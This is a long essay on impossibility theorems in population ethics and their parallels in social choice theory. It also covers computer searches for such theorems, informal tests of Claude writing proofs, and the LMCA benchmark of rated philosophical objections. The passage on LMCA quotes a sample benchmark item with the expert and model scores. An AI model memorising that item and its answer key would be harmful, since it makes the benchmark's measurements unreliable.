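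Where the new doubt should go depends on what a person doubted before. Suppose Anna and Ben each start out 99% sure of four of the five conditions and 80% sure of one. Anna's weak point is Quality Addition and Ben's is Non-Sadism. Suppose also that each treats the conditions as independent, so that the truth of one is no evidence about the others. When they learn that the five can't all be true, the ordinary rules of probability give these results:

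| Condition | Anna before | Anna after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Addition | 80% | 14% | 99% | 96% |
| Non-Sadism | 99% | 96% | 80% | 14% |
| Each of the other three | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

Anna and Ben were 19 percentage points apart on Quality Addition before the proof and are 82 points apart after it, although both accept the proof and have reasoned correctly. The same theorem moves Anna towards the total view and Ben towards something like a critical-level view. A third person who started out 95% sure of every condition would end up about 78% sure of each and have no idea which to reject.

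Moberger describes how Anna uses four of the conditions as premises against the fifth. As with Parfit's three beliefs, someone could argue in the same way against any of the others, but the arguments cancel out only if all the conditions are equally compelling. He adds that even when one condition is clearly the weakest, the other four together may not be more compelling than it is. Suppose you are 90% sure of Quality Addition and 95% sure of each of the others. Your confidence that the other four are all true is about 81%. After learning of the theorem, you should still be about 63% sure of Quality Addition, so it is probably true even though it is the condition most likely to be false.

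Restoring consistency can even leave a person with fewer true beliefs. Suppose exactly one of the five conditions is false. Someone who accepts all five is inconsistent but right about four. Rejecting the false condition would make them right about all five, while rejecting a true one by mistake would leave them right about only three. Rejecting one at random gives 3.4 right answers on average, fewer than before. Rejecting a condition therefore raises the expected number of right answers only for someone with a better than even chance of picking the false one. Anyone else does better to lower their confidence in all five and wait.

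### What several theorems exclude together

Theorems with overlapping conditions exclude more. Arrhenius's theorems of 2003 and 2011 share Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism. The 2003 theorem adds Dominance Addition and a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the 2011 theorem adds Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. That makes seven conditions and 128 patterns. Each theorem excludes four patterns, and one pattern, the acceptance of all seven, is excluded by both, so seven are gone and 121 remain. (This treats the seven as logically independent, which is generous, since Weak Quality Addition is close to being a stronger form of the ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion.)

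Which responses still work matters more than the number of patterns. Anyone who answered the 2003 theorem by giving up only Dominance Addition must now reject another condition, because the 2011 theorem doesn't use Dominance Addition. A person can answer both theorems by rejecting one of the three shared conditions, or one unshared condition from each. The well-known views already do this. The total view violates both the ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion and Weak Quality Addition, and the critical-level view violates both Dominance Addition and Weak Non-Sadism. So the second theorem causes the most trouble for people who had changed their beliefs as little as possible to answer the first, and doesn't force the established theories to change.

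The total view is a definite, consistent ranking of populations, so no valid proof can show that the conditions it meets are inconsistent with each other. The same is true of the average view, the critical-level view and any other ranking that someone can write down. Impossibility theorems alone therefore can't rule out any of these rankings, however many are proved. To single out one ranking, or one family of rankings, we need a characterisation theorem, a proof that only that ranking or family meets every condition on some list. We would then have to argue about whether to accept the list.

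### On which accounts the theorems are progress

Whether this is progress depends on what counts as philosophical progress. Chalmers uses the strictest of the usual measures, which is large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions, with the hard sciences as the benchmark. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed for mathematics in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while philosophers have come close to consensus on almost none of Russell's. On this measure the theorems are not progress, because the big question is how to rank populations, and specialists have not converged on an answer since 1984. A proof can even leave people disagreeing more, as in Anna and Ben's case.

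Chalmers allows for other kinds of progress, though, and his explanation of why convergence is rare fits the theorems closely. A mathematical proof compels agreement because nobody is prepared to deny its premises. Philosophical arguments mostly have premises that an opponent can deny without giving up much, so an argument against a view usually leads its defenders to a more sophisticated version of it. Everyone agrees that the conditions in an impossibility theorem are jointly inconsistent, but nobody has to accept any particular condition. Chalmers notes that philosophers do converge on negative and conditional claims of this sort, such as the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. He counts this as collective knowledge but doesn't think such claims answer the big questions.

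The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017) he argues that people overlook solved problems because they confuse a topic with a question. When philosophers answer one question, another on the same topic takes its place, and it looks as if nothing has happened. Population ethics is a good example. In 1984 Parfit's question was whether there is an acceptable Theory X. If "acceptable" means meeting the conditions in the theorems, the answer is no, given their background assumptions, and nobody knew that in 1984. A different, harder question has replaced it, which is which condition to give up. The theorems are progress on Parfit's question, but a pessimist can correctly reply that he wanted Theory X only because he wanted to know how to rank populations, and that we still don't know.

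David Lewis expected less of philosophy, and the impossibility theorems closely fit his expectations. He wrote in the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983) that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively. They find out what one must accept to keep the theory, and people may still disagree about whether to accept it. As Caviola and colleagues quote him, our intuitions "are simply opinions", and so are our philosophical theories. Counterexamples can show what we must accept to keep one theory at a time, while an impossibility theorem shows that every option requires giving up something plausible.

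Nicholas Rescher, in *The Strife of Systems* (1985), described philosophical problems in general as sets of claims that are each plausible but inconsistent together. Each way of dropping a claim gives rise to a school, and which claim people drop depends on what they value. On his account, permanent disagreement is normal, and philosophy advances by drawing new distinctions that let people keep part of what they had to drop. The 1999 theorem has exactly this form, with one theory for each condition that can be dropped. Population ethics has also drawn new distinctions, including the one between Quantity and the Tradeoff Condition, and the one between having a finite series of slight steps from an excellent life to a poor one and having no such series. Neither distinction was in *Reasons and Persons*.

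In *Thinking about Progress* (2022), Finnur Dellsén, Insa Lawler and James Norton formulate and compare four accounts of philosophical progress, based on closeness to the truth, problem-solving, knowledge and understanding, without adopting any of them. On the account based on understanding, philosophy makes progress when people come to understand something better, whether or not they come to agree. The theorems count as progress on this account too, because someone who has followed one knows how the conditions depend on each other. So does work that makes proofs easier to follow. Thomas's 2016 note proved only a little more than Arrhenius had, but it made the proofs short enough to check, and he found a mistake that had been in print for years. A valid proof that very few people can follow adds much less to understanding.

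The more recent *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) starts from the observation that philosophers publish more and more without converging on the big questions. The abstract of a talk with the same title, on LSE's website, proposes that progress happens in small research communities and not in the profession as a whole. Defenders of the total view have refined their position together, and so have people who give priority to suffering. But a community can agree either because its members have learned something or because those who disagreed went elsewhere, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone. Knutsson suspects that the second has happened in population ethics.

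Low convergence also doesn't show that nobody's judgement can be trusted. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* separates pessimism about progress, measured by convergence on the biggest questions, from pessimism about individual philosophers' reliability. Population ethics gives good reason for pessimism about progress but weaker reason to doubt individuals, since a person who accepts five inconsistent conditions may still be right about four.

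### Does pricing a theory refute anything?

A reader may object that no theory is ever eliminated on any of the accounts on which the theorems are progress. We learn which plausible principles each theory must reject, its defenders accept this, and the list of theories is as long as before.

The theorems refute a set of beliefs that many people held together, not a ranking. They also weaken a common argument against the total view. Before 1984, someone could hope to refute that view by pointing out that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, assuming that some better theory had no such implication. But if every theory has an implication of this kind, the critic must also show that the alternative's implications are less bad. The first claim of the 29 signatories is an application of this point.

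People can also rule out a theory by agreeing that one of its implications is unacceptable. Caviola and colleagues report that moral philosophers tend to reject the average view because of its implications about adding miserable people, and this is probably the field's widest agreement about any particular ranking. But the agreement came from examples like the two hells, and the theorems contributed little to it. It also depends on a shared sense of which implications are unacceptable. The participants who had to choose between two hells leaned, on average, towards the larger one, so many of them accepted an implication that most specialists think rules out a theory.

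A theorem with five conditions could refute a ranking if four of them were what Chalmers calls consensus premises, claims that hardly anyone in the field would deny. The theorem would then be a decisive argument against the fifth condition and every theory that depends on it. No existing theorem has this form. Each condition in the 1999 theorem conflicts with some view that philosophers defend, and even Egalitarian Dominance conflicts with strict person-affecting views.

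## Have impossibility theorems on other questions led to solutions?

Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem, which is about combining people's preferences, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Economists found ways around it, so if population ethics resembles Arrow's problem, its deadlock may be temporary. There has been less progress on several later theorems in ethics.

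### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank the options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting runs in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Arrow asked whether any other method of turning individual rankings into one social ranking does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions in their now standard form:

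- Unrestricted Domain: the method gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- Social Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

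If there are at least three options, no method meets all five. Two people, Ruth and Sam, are enough to show why. Suppose that when Ruth prefers x to y and Sam prefers y to x, the method ranks x above y. By Independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way, whatever they think of other options. Now suppose Ruth ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, and Sam ranks them y, z, x. The method ranks x above y, and since both people prefer y to z, it also ranks y above z. By transitivity, it ranks x above z, although Sam prefers z to x. By Independence, Ruth must then get her way whenever she prefers x to z and Sam prefers z to x. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that she is a dictator. The same follows if the method instead ties x and y at the start, because y is still above z, so x is above z and Ruth gets her way on that pair.

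### Two ways around it

Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings of the options. If Ruth prefers x and Sam prefers y, a method in this framework can't take account of how much each stands to gain or who is worse off. Arrow left this information out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended the framework so that a method could use numbers for each person's welfare, and asked which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful. The table gives a small example.

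| Option | Ruth | Sam | Total | Lowest level | People below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| y | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

If we can compare gains and losses between people, Ruth's gain of 4 from x outweighs Sam's loss of 2, and the utilitarian rule ranks x first. If we can compare levels, Sam in x is worse off than anyone in y, so maximin, which ranks outcomes by their worst-off person, ranks y first. If we know only who falls below zero, we can count those people, as some poverty measures do, and y again comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rules of all three kinds meet the other conditions on Arrow's list.

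Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if we measure each person's welfare numerically, as long as different people's scales can't be compared. We could then multiply Sam's numbers by ten without changing any fact about Sam's welfare, but the totals would become −1 for x and 15 for y, and the utilitarian ranking would reverse.

The other way around the theorem is to narrow the range of preferences the method has to handle. Suppose three flatmates vote on whether to heat their flat to 17, 20 or 23 degrees. The first ranks the options 17, 20, 23, the second 23, 20, 17, and the third 20, 23, 17. Majority voting puts 20 first, 23 second and 17 last, with no circle. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that circles can't arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they lie to either side of the voter's favourite. Nobody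 then ranks the middle option of any three last. In Condorcet's example, each option is last for somebody, so no arrangement on a line works.

These are real solutions. Health economists and critics of standard cost-benefit analysis have used Sen's framework, and majority voting works where people disagree along one dimension. But these solutions didn't settle which rule is right. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and differences in welfare are comparable between people, a short list of conditions leaves only two kinds of rule, one that follows total welfare and one that gives absolute priority to the worst-off. That is much better than having no rule at all, but choosing between the two is the old dispute between utilitarians and followers of John Rawls.

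Relaxing other conditions achieved less. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if we require transitivity only for "better than" and not for "equally good", the methods that become available give each member of some group a veto.

### Theorems that pick out a rule

The most influential characterisation theorem in ethics is older than the one by Deschamps and Gevers. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few conditions about gambles lead to a utilitarian sum. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles and the social ranking of gambles both obey the expected-utility axioms. These are consistency rules that require gambles to be ranked by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

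Two gambles on a fair coin are enough to show how the sum arises. In the first, Ruth gets one unit of utility if the coin lands heads, and Sam gets one unit if it lands tails. In the second, both get one unit on heads and nothing on tails. Each of them has an even chance of one unit either way, so both are indifferent, and the social ranking must treat the gambles as equally good. If it also obeys expected utility, the social values of the outcomes must satisfy this equation:

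V(only Ruth gains) + V(only Sam gains) = V(both gain) + V(nobody gains)

If we set the value of nobody gaining at zero, the value of both gaining is the sum of the values of each gaining alone. Harsanyi's general result is that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal only if we also assume that everybody counts the same and that we can compare units of utility between people.

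Someone who cares about equality will prefer the second gamble, because it leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. They have to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, and critics have often chosen the one that requires the social ranking to follow expected utility theory. In 1967 Peter Diamond imagined a good that can go to only one of two people. If giving it to Ruth is just as good as giving it to Sam, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is just as good too. But many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ruth and Sam each a fair chance.

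The same proof can be read as a characterisation or an impossibility, depending on which conditions a person accepts. A utilitarian reads Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for adding up welfare, but if an egalitarian adds the condition that unequal outcomes are worse in themselves, no ranking can meet all the conditions.

This has happened in population ethics too. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson characterised a family of critical-level rules. Besides three conditions that Sakamoto also uses, including continuity, they assume independence (unaffected people make no difference to a comparison) and that at least one population has a level at which adding a life is neutral. Every ranking that meets these conditions uses a formula of the following kind, where c is the critical level and g is any continuous curve that rises with welfare:

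V = [g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)]

If g is a straight line, this is the ordinary critical-level view, and if g flattens out as welfare rises, gains to the worse-off count for more. The theorem narrows the possible rankings down to a choice of one curve, g, and one number, c, which is a lot of progress for anyone who accepts the conditions. But c has to be above zero to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and exactly zero to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, so the same theorem is an impossibility result for anyone who insists on avoiding both.

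### Theorems that led to further dilemmas

One of Sen's own impossibility theorems was less successful in leading to a solution. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) used a minimal condition of liberty, which requires that at least two people each have some private matter that their own preference decides. He proved that no method of combining individual preferences can meet both this condition and Weak Pareto, handle every combination of preferences, and avoid cyclic rankings.

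In his example, Lewd and Prude have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so that is better too, and the ranking is circular.

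Knowing how strongly each man feels wouldn't help, because the liberty condition lets each decide regardless of how strongly the other objects. Restricting preferences does help, since the circle can't arise if neither man minds what the other reads. But rights matter most when other people do mind, so the restriction excludes the cases the condition was meant for. The abstract of *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of the paradox also affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and that restricting preferences is not an easy solution there either.

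Other critics say that Sen's condition misdescribes rights, which are about what people may do and not about how to rank outcomes. But if each man decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, so respecting their rights still gives a result that both think is worse than Prude alone reading it.

Amanda Askell's thesis *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) is about worlds with infinitely many people. She uses four conditions. First, "at least as good as" is transitive. Second, making some people better off and nobody worse off improves a world. Third, the people in a world could have swapped places with each other or with other possible people. Fourth, if two pairs of worlds are exactly alike except for who lives in them, both pairs are ranked the same way.

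Suppose two worlds, Left and Right, have no inhabitants in common. Each has infinitely many people at level 1 and infinitely many at level 0, and they are otherwise alike. If Left is at least as good as Right, then Right must be at least as good as Left, because the two differ only in who lives in them. So they are equally good. Raising one person in Left from 0 to 1 makes Left better. But Left still has infinitely many people at each level, so by the same reasoning it must still be exactly as good as Right. This contradiction means that neither world can be at least as good as the other. Askell shows that this kind of incomparability is everywhere among infinite worlds.

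Infinite worlds contain extra information, since people have positions in space and time. In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing totals within larger and larger regions. On this approach, a world where two of every three places have someone at level 1 is better than one where only one in three does, if everyone else is at 0. But because both worlds have infinitely many people at each level, the same people could live in both at the same levels, just in different places. We could then make everyone in the second world very slightly better off, and it would still rank as worse. Using positions therefore gives us a ranking, but one that violates the condition that helping everyone is an improvement. We could also avoid the problem by ranking only finite worlds, but cosmologists haven't ruled out that the universe is infinite.

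Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who repaired Arrhenius's proof, studied a dilemma about risk in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have given up a certain year for a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. You can accept the final gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, or refuse a swap along the way, which they call timid because it means passing up a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that "better than" is transitive.

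Restricting the domain can help here, but more information can't, since the example already gives every probability and payoff. If nobody can live longer than a thousand years, the chain ends after three swaps, and most people would accept the final ticket. But this solution depends on knowing that there is a limit on lifespan.

### Does the trouble come from population size?

In *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that Parfit's problem is one case of a general difficulty in weighing different values on one scale. His theorem has four conditions: we can rank all outcomes; total welfare is one of the things that matter; no single value can outweigh every shortfall in all the others just by growing large enough; and no value reaches a point where large additions to it count for almost nothing.

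Suppose an outcome gets points for culture, dignity and total welfare. If the points for welfare can grow without limit, enough drab lives will outweigh any loss of culture and dignity, which breaks the third condition. If they must stay below a ceiling, say 100 points, a world that already has 99 can gain less than one more, so no amount of extra happiness could make up for losing one point of culture. That breaks the fourth condition. The ceilings in Theory X′ and in Sakamoto's formula have the same effect.

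Cowen then describes cases in which nobody's existence is at stake. In his Paradox of the Chairs, we can give twenty million people fantastically happy lives or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable. If the twenty million each gain 50 levels, their total gain is one billion, but 100 billion people who each gain just over a hundredth of a level gain more in total. In another case, a torture lasting 200 million years counts as less bad than a large enough number of slightly uncomfortable chairs. A ceiling on the value of new lives, or of lives at a low level, doesn't resolve either case, because the people affected already exist and may be very well off.

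I find this the most useful part of his argument. Condition β, which follows from two of Arrhenius's conditions when welfare has no gaps, has the same structure. It compares large losses to some people with tiny gains to many others in a population of fixed size. So part of the difficulty in population ethics would remain even if every population had the same number of people.

The theorem itself is less impressive. Its third and fourth conditions almost directly contradict each other, since one limits how much welfare can count and the other forbids the effect of such a limit. Cowen concedes that the fourth is the weakest, and someone can reject it without giving up much that they cared about. Arrhenius's theorems are harder to escape because their conditions conflict less directly.

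Cowen also says that Sen's solution to Arrow's problem only moves the dictatorship from one person to one value, because total welfare can now override everything else. This goes too far, because a sum of welfare meets the conditions that Arrow wanted to keep and is a usable rule for a fixed group of people. Cowen shows only that it fails further conditions, which Arrow never required.

He also argues that if every ranking has an ugly implication, we should distrust attempts to establish one view by eliminating its rivals. That counts against the usual defence of the total view, which is that every alternative is worse, and equally against the same defence of any other view.

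### Does population ethics have either way out?

Arrow's conditions were incompatible because his framework excluded relevant information, which Sen could add back. The conditions in Arrhenius's theorems are incompatible even when a ranking can use every fact about everyone's welfare, including the exact levels, differences between people and position of zero that the total view already uses.

Any new information would therefore have to be of a different kind, and population ethicists have tried several. Critical-level views must specify which positive welfare level is critical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ratios between welfare levels can't determine it. If the critical level is 10, one person at 25 (contributing 15) is better than two people at 17 (contributing 14). If we multiply the welfare numbers by ten but keep the critical level at 10, the two people are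 better, by 320 to 240. So the rule makes sense only if some particular quality of life is special, and a critical-level view that uses such a level still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Person-affecting views use information about who exists in which outcome, but they violate Egalitarian Dominance. Lexical views use information about kinds of goods and are the closest parallel to Sen's solution. Carlson's two-number scale avoided most of Arrhenius's theorems, but Thornley's later conditions about small risks nearly removed that way out. Nobody has ruled out further kinds of information. But Sen's addition removed the conflict between Arrow's remaining conditions, whereas each addition in population ethics has so far conflicted with another condition that people find hard to give up.

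Restricting the domain is easier. If no population can exceed some size, the proofs fail, because they assume that enough people can always be added to make up for a loss. With a limit of one trillion people, for example, the total view ranks no permitted population at welfare level 1 above ten billion people at level 100.

But the total view still ranks 101 billion people at level 1 above one billion at level 100. Sakamoto gives a smaller example, in which 101 people at level 1 have a higher total than ten people at level 10. These comparisons depend on how many times larger one population is than the other, and the number of people alive has grown more than a thousandfold since farming began. A limit strict enough to prevent every such comparison would also exclude many populations that a ranking ought to cover. A looser limit would make the theorems inapplicable, but the total view would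 still have implications that its critics reject, and the critical-level view would still prefer one life of misery to a modest number of lives barely worth living.

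## Can AI systems already find theorems of this kind?

Computer programs have been proving impossibility theorems in social choice, the field that grew out of Arrow's work, since 2009. The early programs, which were not AI systems in today's sense, worked out whether any rule could meet a set of conditions that researchers had written as logical formulas. AI models that propose conditions and write proofs in ordinary prose are much newer, and there is little evidence yet of how well they do this in ethics.

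### Arrow's theorem by computer

The smallest interesting case of Arrow's problem has two voters who rank three options without ties. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations of votes. A voting method picks one of six social rankings for each combination, so there are 6³⁶ possible methods, or about 10²⁸, which is too many for any computer to go through one at a time.

In 2009 the computer scientists Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin found a way around this, described in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (Chatterjee and Sen 2014; this is Arunava Sen, not Amartya Sen). They first proved by hand that if an acceptable method existed for any larger number of voters and options, one would also exist for two voters and three options. Ruling out the small case therefore rules out every larger one. Their program then built methods one combination of votes at a time.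 Whenever a partial method broke one of the conditions, the program dropped it and every other method that began the same way. The search takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. In the version that uses pure logic, the small case has 35,973 yes-or-no variables and 106,354 constraints on them, according to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016).

Arrow's theorem already had several proofs, so one more added little. But Tang and Lin also dropped every condition on the voting method except Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and found that only 94 of the 10²⁸ methods satisfied it. Two of them copy one voter's ranking, two reverse one voter's ranking, and six give the same ranking whatever the votes are. The other 84 fix everything except the order of two neighbouring options. For example, a method might always put C last and use the votes on A and B to order those two.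 The two voters can vote on A and B in four ways, which allows 16 rules, and 14 of these depend on the votes. There are six ways to choose which pair stays open and whether the third option goes above or below it, and 6 × 14 = 84.

Tang and Lin read through this list and arrived at a new theorem: no method that satisfies Independence is worth having, whatever the number of voters and options. Earlier Arrow-type theorems had all used at least one further condition. Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have guessed this result without a computer. The program produced the 94 methods, but people saw the pattern in them.

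### Every combination of twenty conditions

In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014, first published in a journal in 2011), Geist and Endriss also let the program choose which conditions to combine. They studied how to rank sets of objects, given a ranking of the objects. Suppose you will receive one prize from a bag, with no say over which. You know how you rank the prizes and want to rank the bags.

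Two conditions on a ranking of the bags seem obvious. Dominance requires that adding a prize better than everything in a bag makes the bag better, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the bag worse. Independence, which differs from Arrow's condition, requires that if one bag is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse their order. In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more prizes, no complete and transitive ranking of the bags meets both conditions.

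Their proof is short. Number the prizes from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The two conditions imply that a bag is exactly as good as one containing only its best and worst prizes. For instance, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so adding prize 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}. Also, {1} is better than {1, 2}, so adding prize 3 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 3}, and the two bags are therefore equally good.

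If {3} is better than {2, 5}, adding prize 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle prizes makes {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This contradicts Dominance, because prize 2 is better than everything in the first bag. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding prize 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, and filling in the middle again makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This also contradicts Dominance, because prize 5 is worse than everything in the second bag.

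A program can reach the same result without any such insight. Six prizes make 63 different bags, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways to rank 63 bags if ties are allowed, so checking them all is impossible. Geist and Endriss instead assigned a yes-or-no variable to every statement of the form "this bag is at least as good as that one", and likewise for single prizes, which makes 63² + 6² = 4,005 variables. Each condition becomes a long list of constraints on these variables. They gave the constraints to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of the variables that satisfy every constraint. The solver established in about five seconds that no such values exist.

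This settles the case of exactly six prizes. To get a general theorem, Geist and Endriss proved that if a list of conditions of a certain logical form is inconsistent for some number of objects, it is inconsistent for every larger number (the Preservation Theorem). The twenty conditions they took from the literature all have this form, so any contradiction in a small case extends to all larger ones.

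Twenty conditions can be combined in about a million ways, whereas the five conditions in Arrhenius's 1999 theorem can be combined in 32. Geist and Endriss checked every combination for up to eight objects, about 8.4 million problems in total. At one second each, this would have taken about 100 days. But adding a condition to an inconsistent list can't make it consistent, so most answers followed from earlier ones. The whole search took about a day on a single processor core.

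The program found 312,432 inconsistent combinations, nearly a third of the total. Most contained conditions that the contradiction didn't need. Once Geist and Endriss counted only the smallest inconsistent combinations, 84 theorems were left. For 79 of these, the solver also produced a proof that other software can check.

Some of the 84 were already known and others followed easily from known results, but several were new. One of the new ones corrected a published result. In 2000 Walter Bossert, one of the economists behind the critical-level view, and two co-authors published a theorem stating that four conditions pick out a particular kind of ranking. Another economist, Ritxar Arlegi, showed in 2003 that the theorem was wrong, and the program later established that no ranking meets all four conditions.

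The method doesn't carry over directly to population ethics. Chatterjee and Sen point out that it suits problems with finitely many possibilities, and doubt that it will help with problems about probabilities or continuous quantities. Many of Arrhenius's conditions are also hard to test on small populations, because they require only that *some* number of people is enough. A ranking might satisfy Quantity by using a trillion extra people, yet appear to violate it if we looked only at populations of up to a hundred. A contradiction among small populations therefore doesn't prove that there is one among all populations, and someone would first have to prove by hand a reduction that gets around this. A solver also can't produce a condition that nobody has written down.

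### Three proofs from Claude

Language models don't have these two limitations, since they can propose conditions and write proofs about populations of any size. In 2026 a blogger who had a proof in population ethics tested this informally. They reasoned that the well-known proofs in moral philosophy are not hard as mathematics, and that mathematics undergraduates routinely write harder ones. The hard part, they thought, is finding conditions whose inconsistency is informative and not already known, and a model can try many more ideas than a person can. The blogger ran three sessions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with different guidance in each.

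| What Claude set out to prove | The blogger's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral uncertainty offers no escape from Arrhenius's theorem | Somewhat interesting | The result seems obvious without a proof |
| A view that aims both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most severe individual complaints either breaks transitivity or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting | The definition of reducing complaints does all the work, and welfare plays no part |
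| No AI agent can meet five reasonable conditions on how an aligned agent should behave | Uninteresting | It is a special case of Sen's theorem about the Paretian liberal |

The first result is that dividing one's confidence between moral theories doesn't provide a way around the impossibility theorems. For example, someone who is 60% confident in the total view and 40% confident in a critical-level view can't avoid them by weighing the two. A commenter with experience of formal philosophy explained that Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 covers every complete and transitive ranking, including one that combines two theories. Arrhenius's later theorems don't assume completeness. Claude's conclusion was correct, but a couple of sentences are enough to establish it.

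The commenter also found the proof badly made. It included an axiom called Agreement but never used it. Claude wrote that Agreement played almost no role, then defended it as blocking one way to avoid the impossibility, and finally conceded that the impossibility holds without it. The commenter thought another of Claude's proofs about population ethics looked sloppy, but didn't check it. One of its axioms required a ranking to compare any two populations that differ by no more than "some fixed bounded amount", and explained this with an "e.g." in the middle of the formal statement. Any two finite populations differ by some bounded amount, so the axiom is either much stronger than it looks or has no clear meaning.

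The commenter thought models were surprisingly poor at formal philosophy in general, even at the parts closest to mathematics, such as inventing proofs and finding counterexamples. One possible cause is that developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers, which is much harder in philosophy. Another is that models learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but a lot of bad philosophy.

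All this is weak evidence about what AI systems could do with more effort. It comes from three short sessions and one person's judgement, and the blogger checked the proofs only quickly. The commenter suspected that Claude had been running without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, but didn't expect turning it on to help much. The blogger suggested having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy throw out the trivial ones. This might work for some of the faults, since Claude had noticed without prompting that its second proof depended only on one definition and that its third was a special case of a known theorem. A program like Geist and Endriss's, which tests whether a contradiction survives without each condition, would have caught the unused axiom. Neither filter can show whether a theorem is worth having.

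Mathematics has moved much faster. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open problems.

### How well do models judge arguments?

Even a perfect search for inconsistent conditions would not settle whether the conditions express anything we care about. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with voting. Whether a set of voting axioms is inconsistent has a definite answer, but whether a formal definition captures the intuitive idea behind it is what they call a conceptual question. Such questions have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, though we can still make progress on them by considering arguments.

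The LMCA benchmark is meant to measure how good AI models are at questions like "is utilitarianism true?" Nobody can mark an answer to such a question as right or wrong, so experts rate individual objections instead. Each item consists of a short text defending a position and an objection to it. The experts score the objection on several dimensions, such as how central the point it attacks is and how successfully it attacks that point, and give an overall rating. A model then rates the same objections.

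One text presents an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three human raters scored this objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. They gave almost full marks to the objection that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored the first objection at 0.9.

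Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports each model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The current version of the benchmark has 1,461 objections to 560 texts. Because experts don't fully agree with each other, its developers estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85.

In August 2026 they combined LMCA with two other tests, described by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*.

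| Test | What a model has to do | Scored items | Weight in the index | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate objections as experts do | 1,461 | 60% | About 85 |
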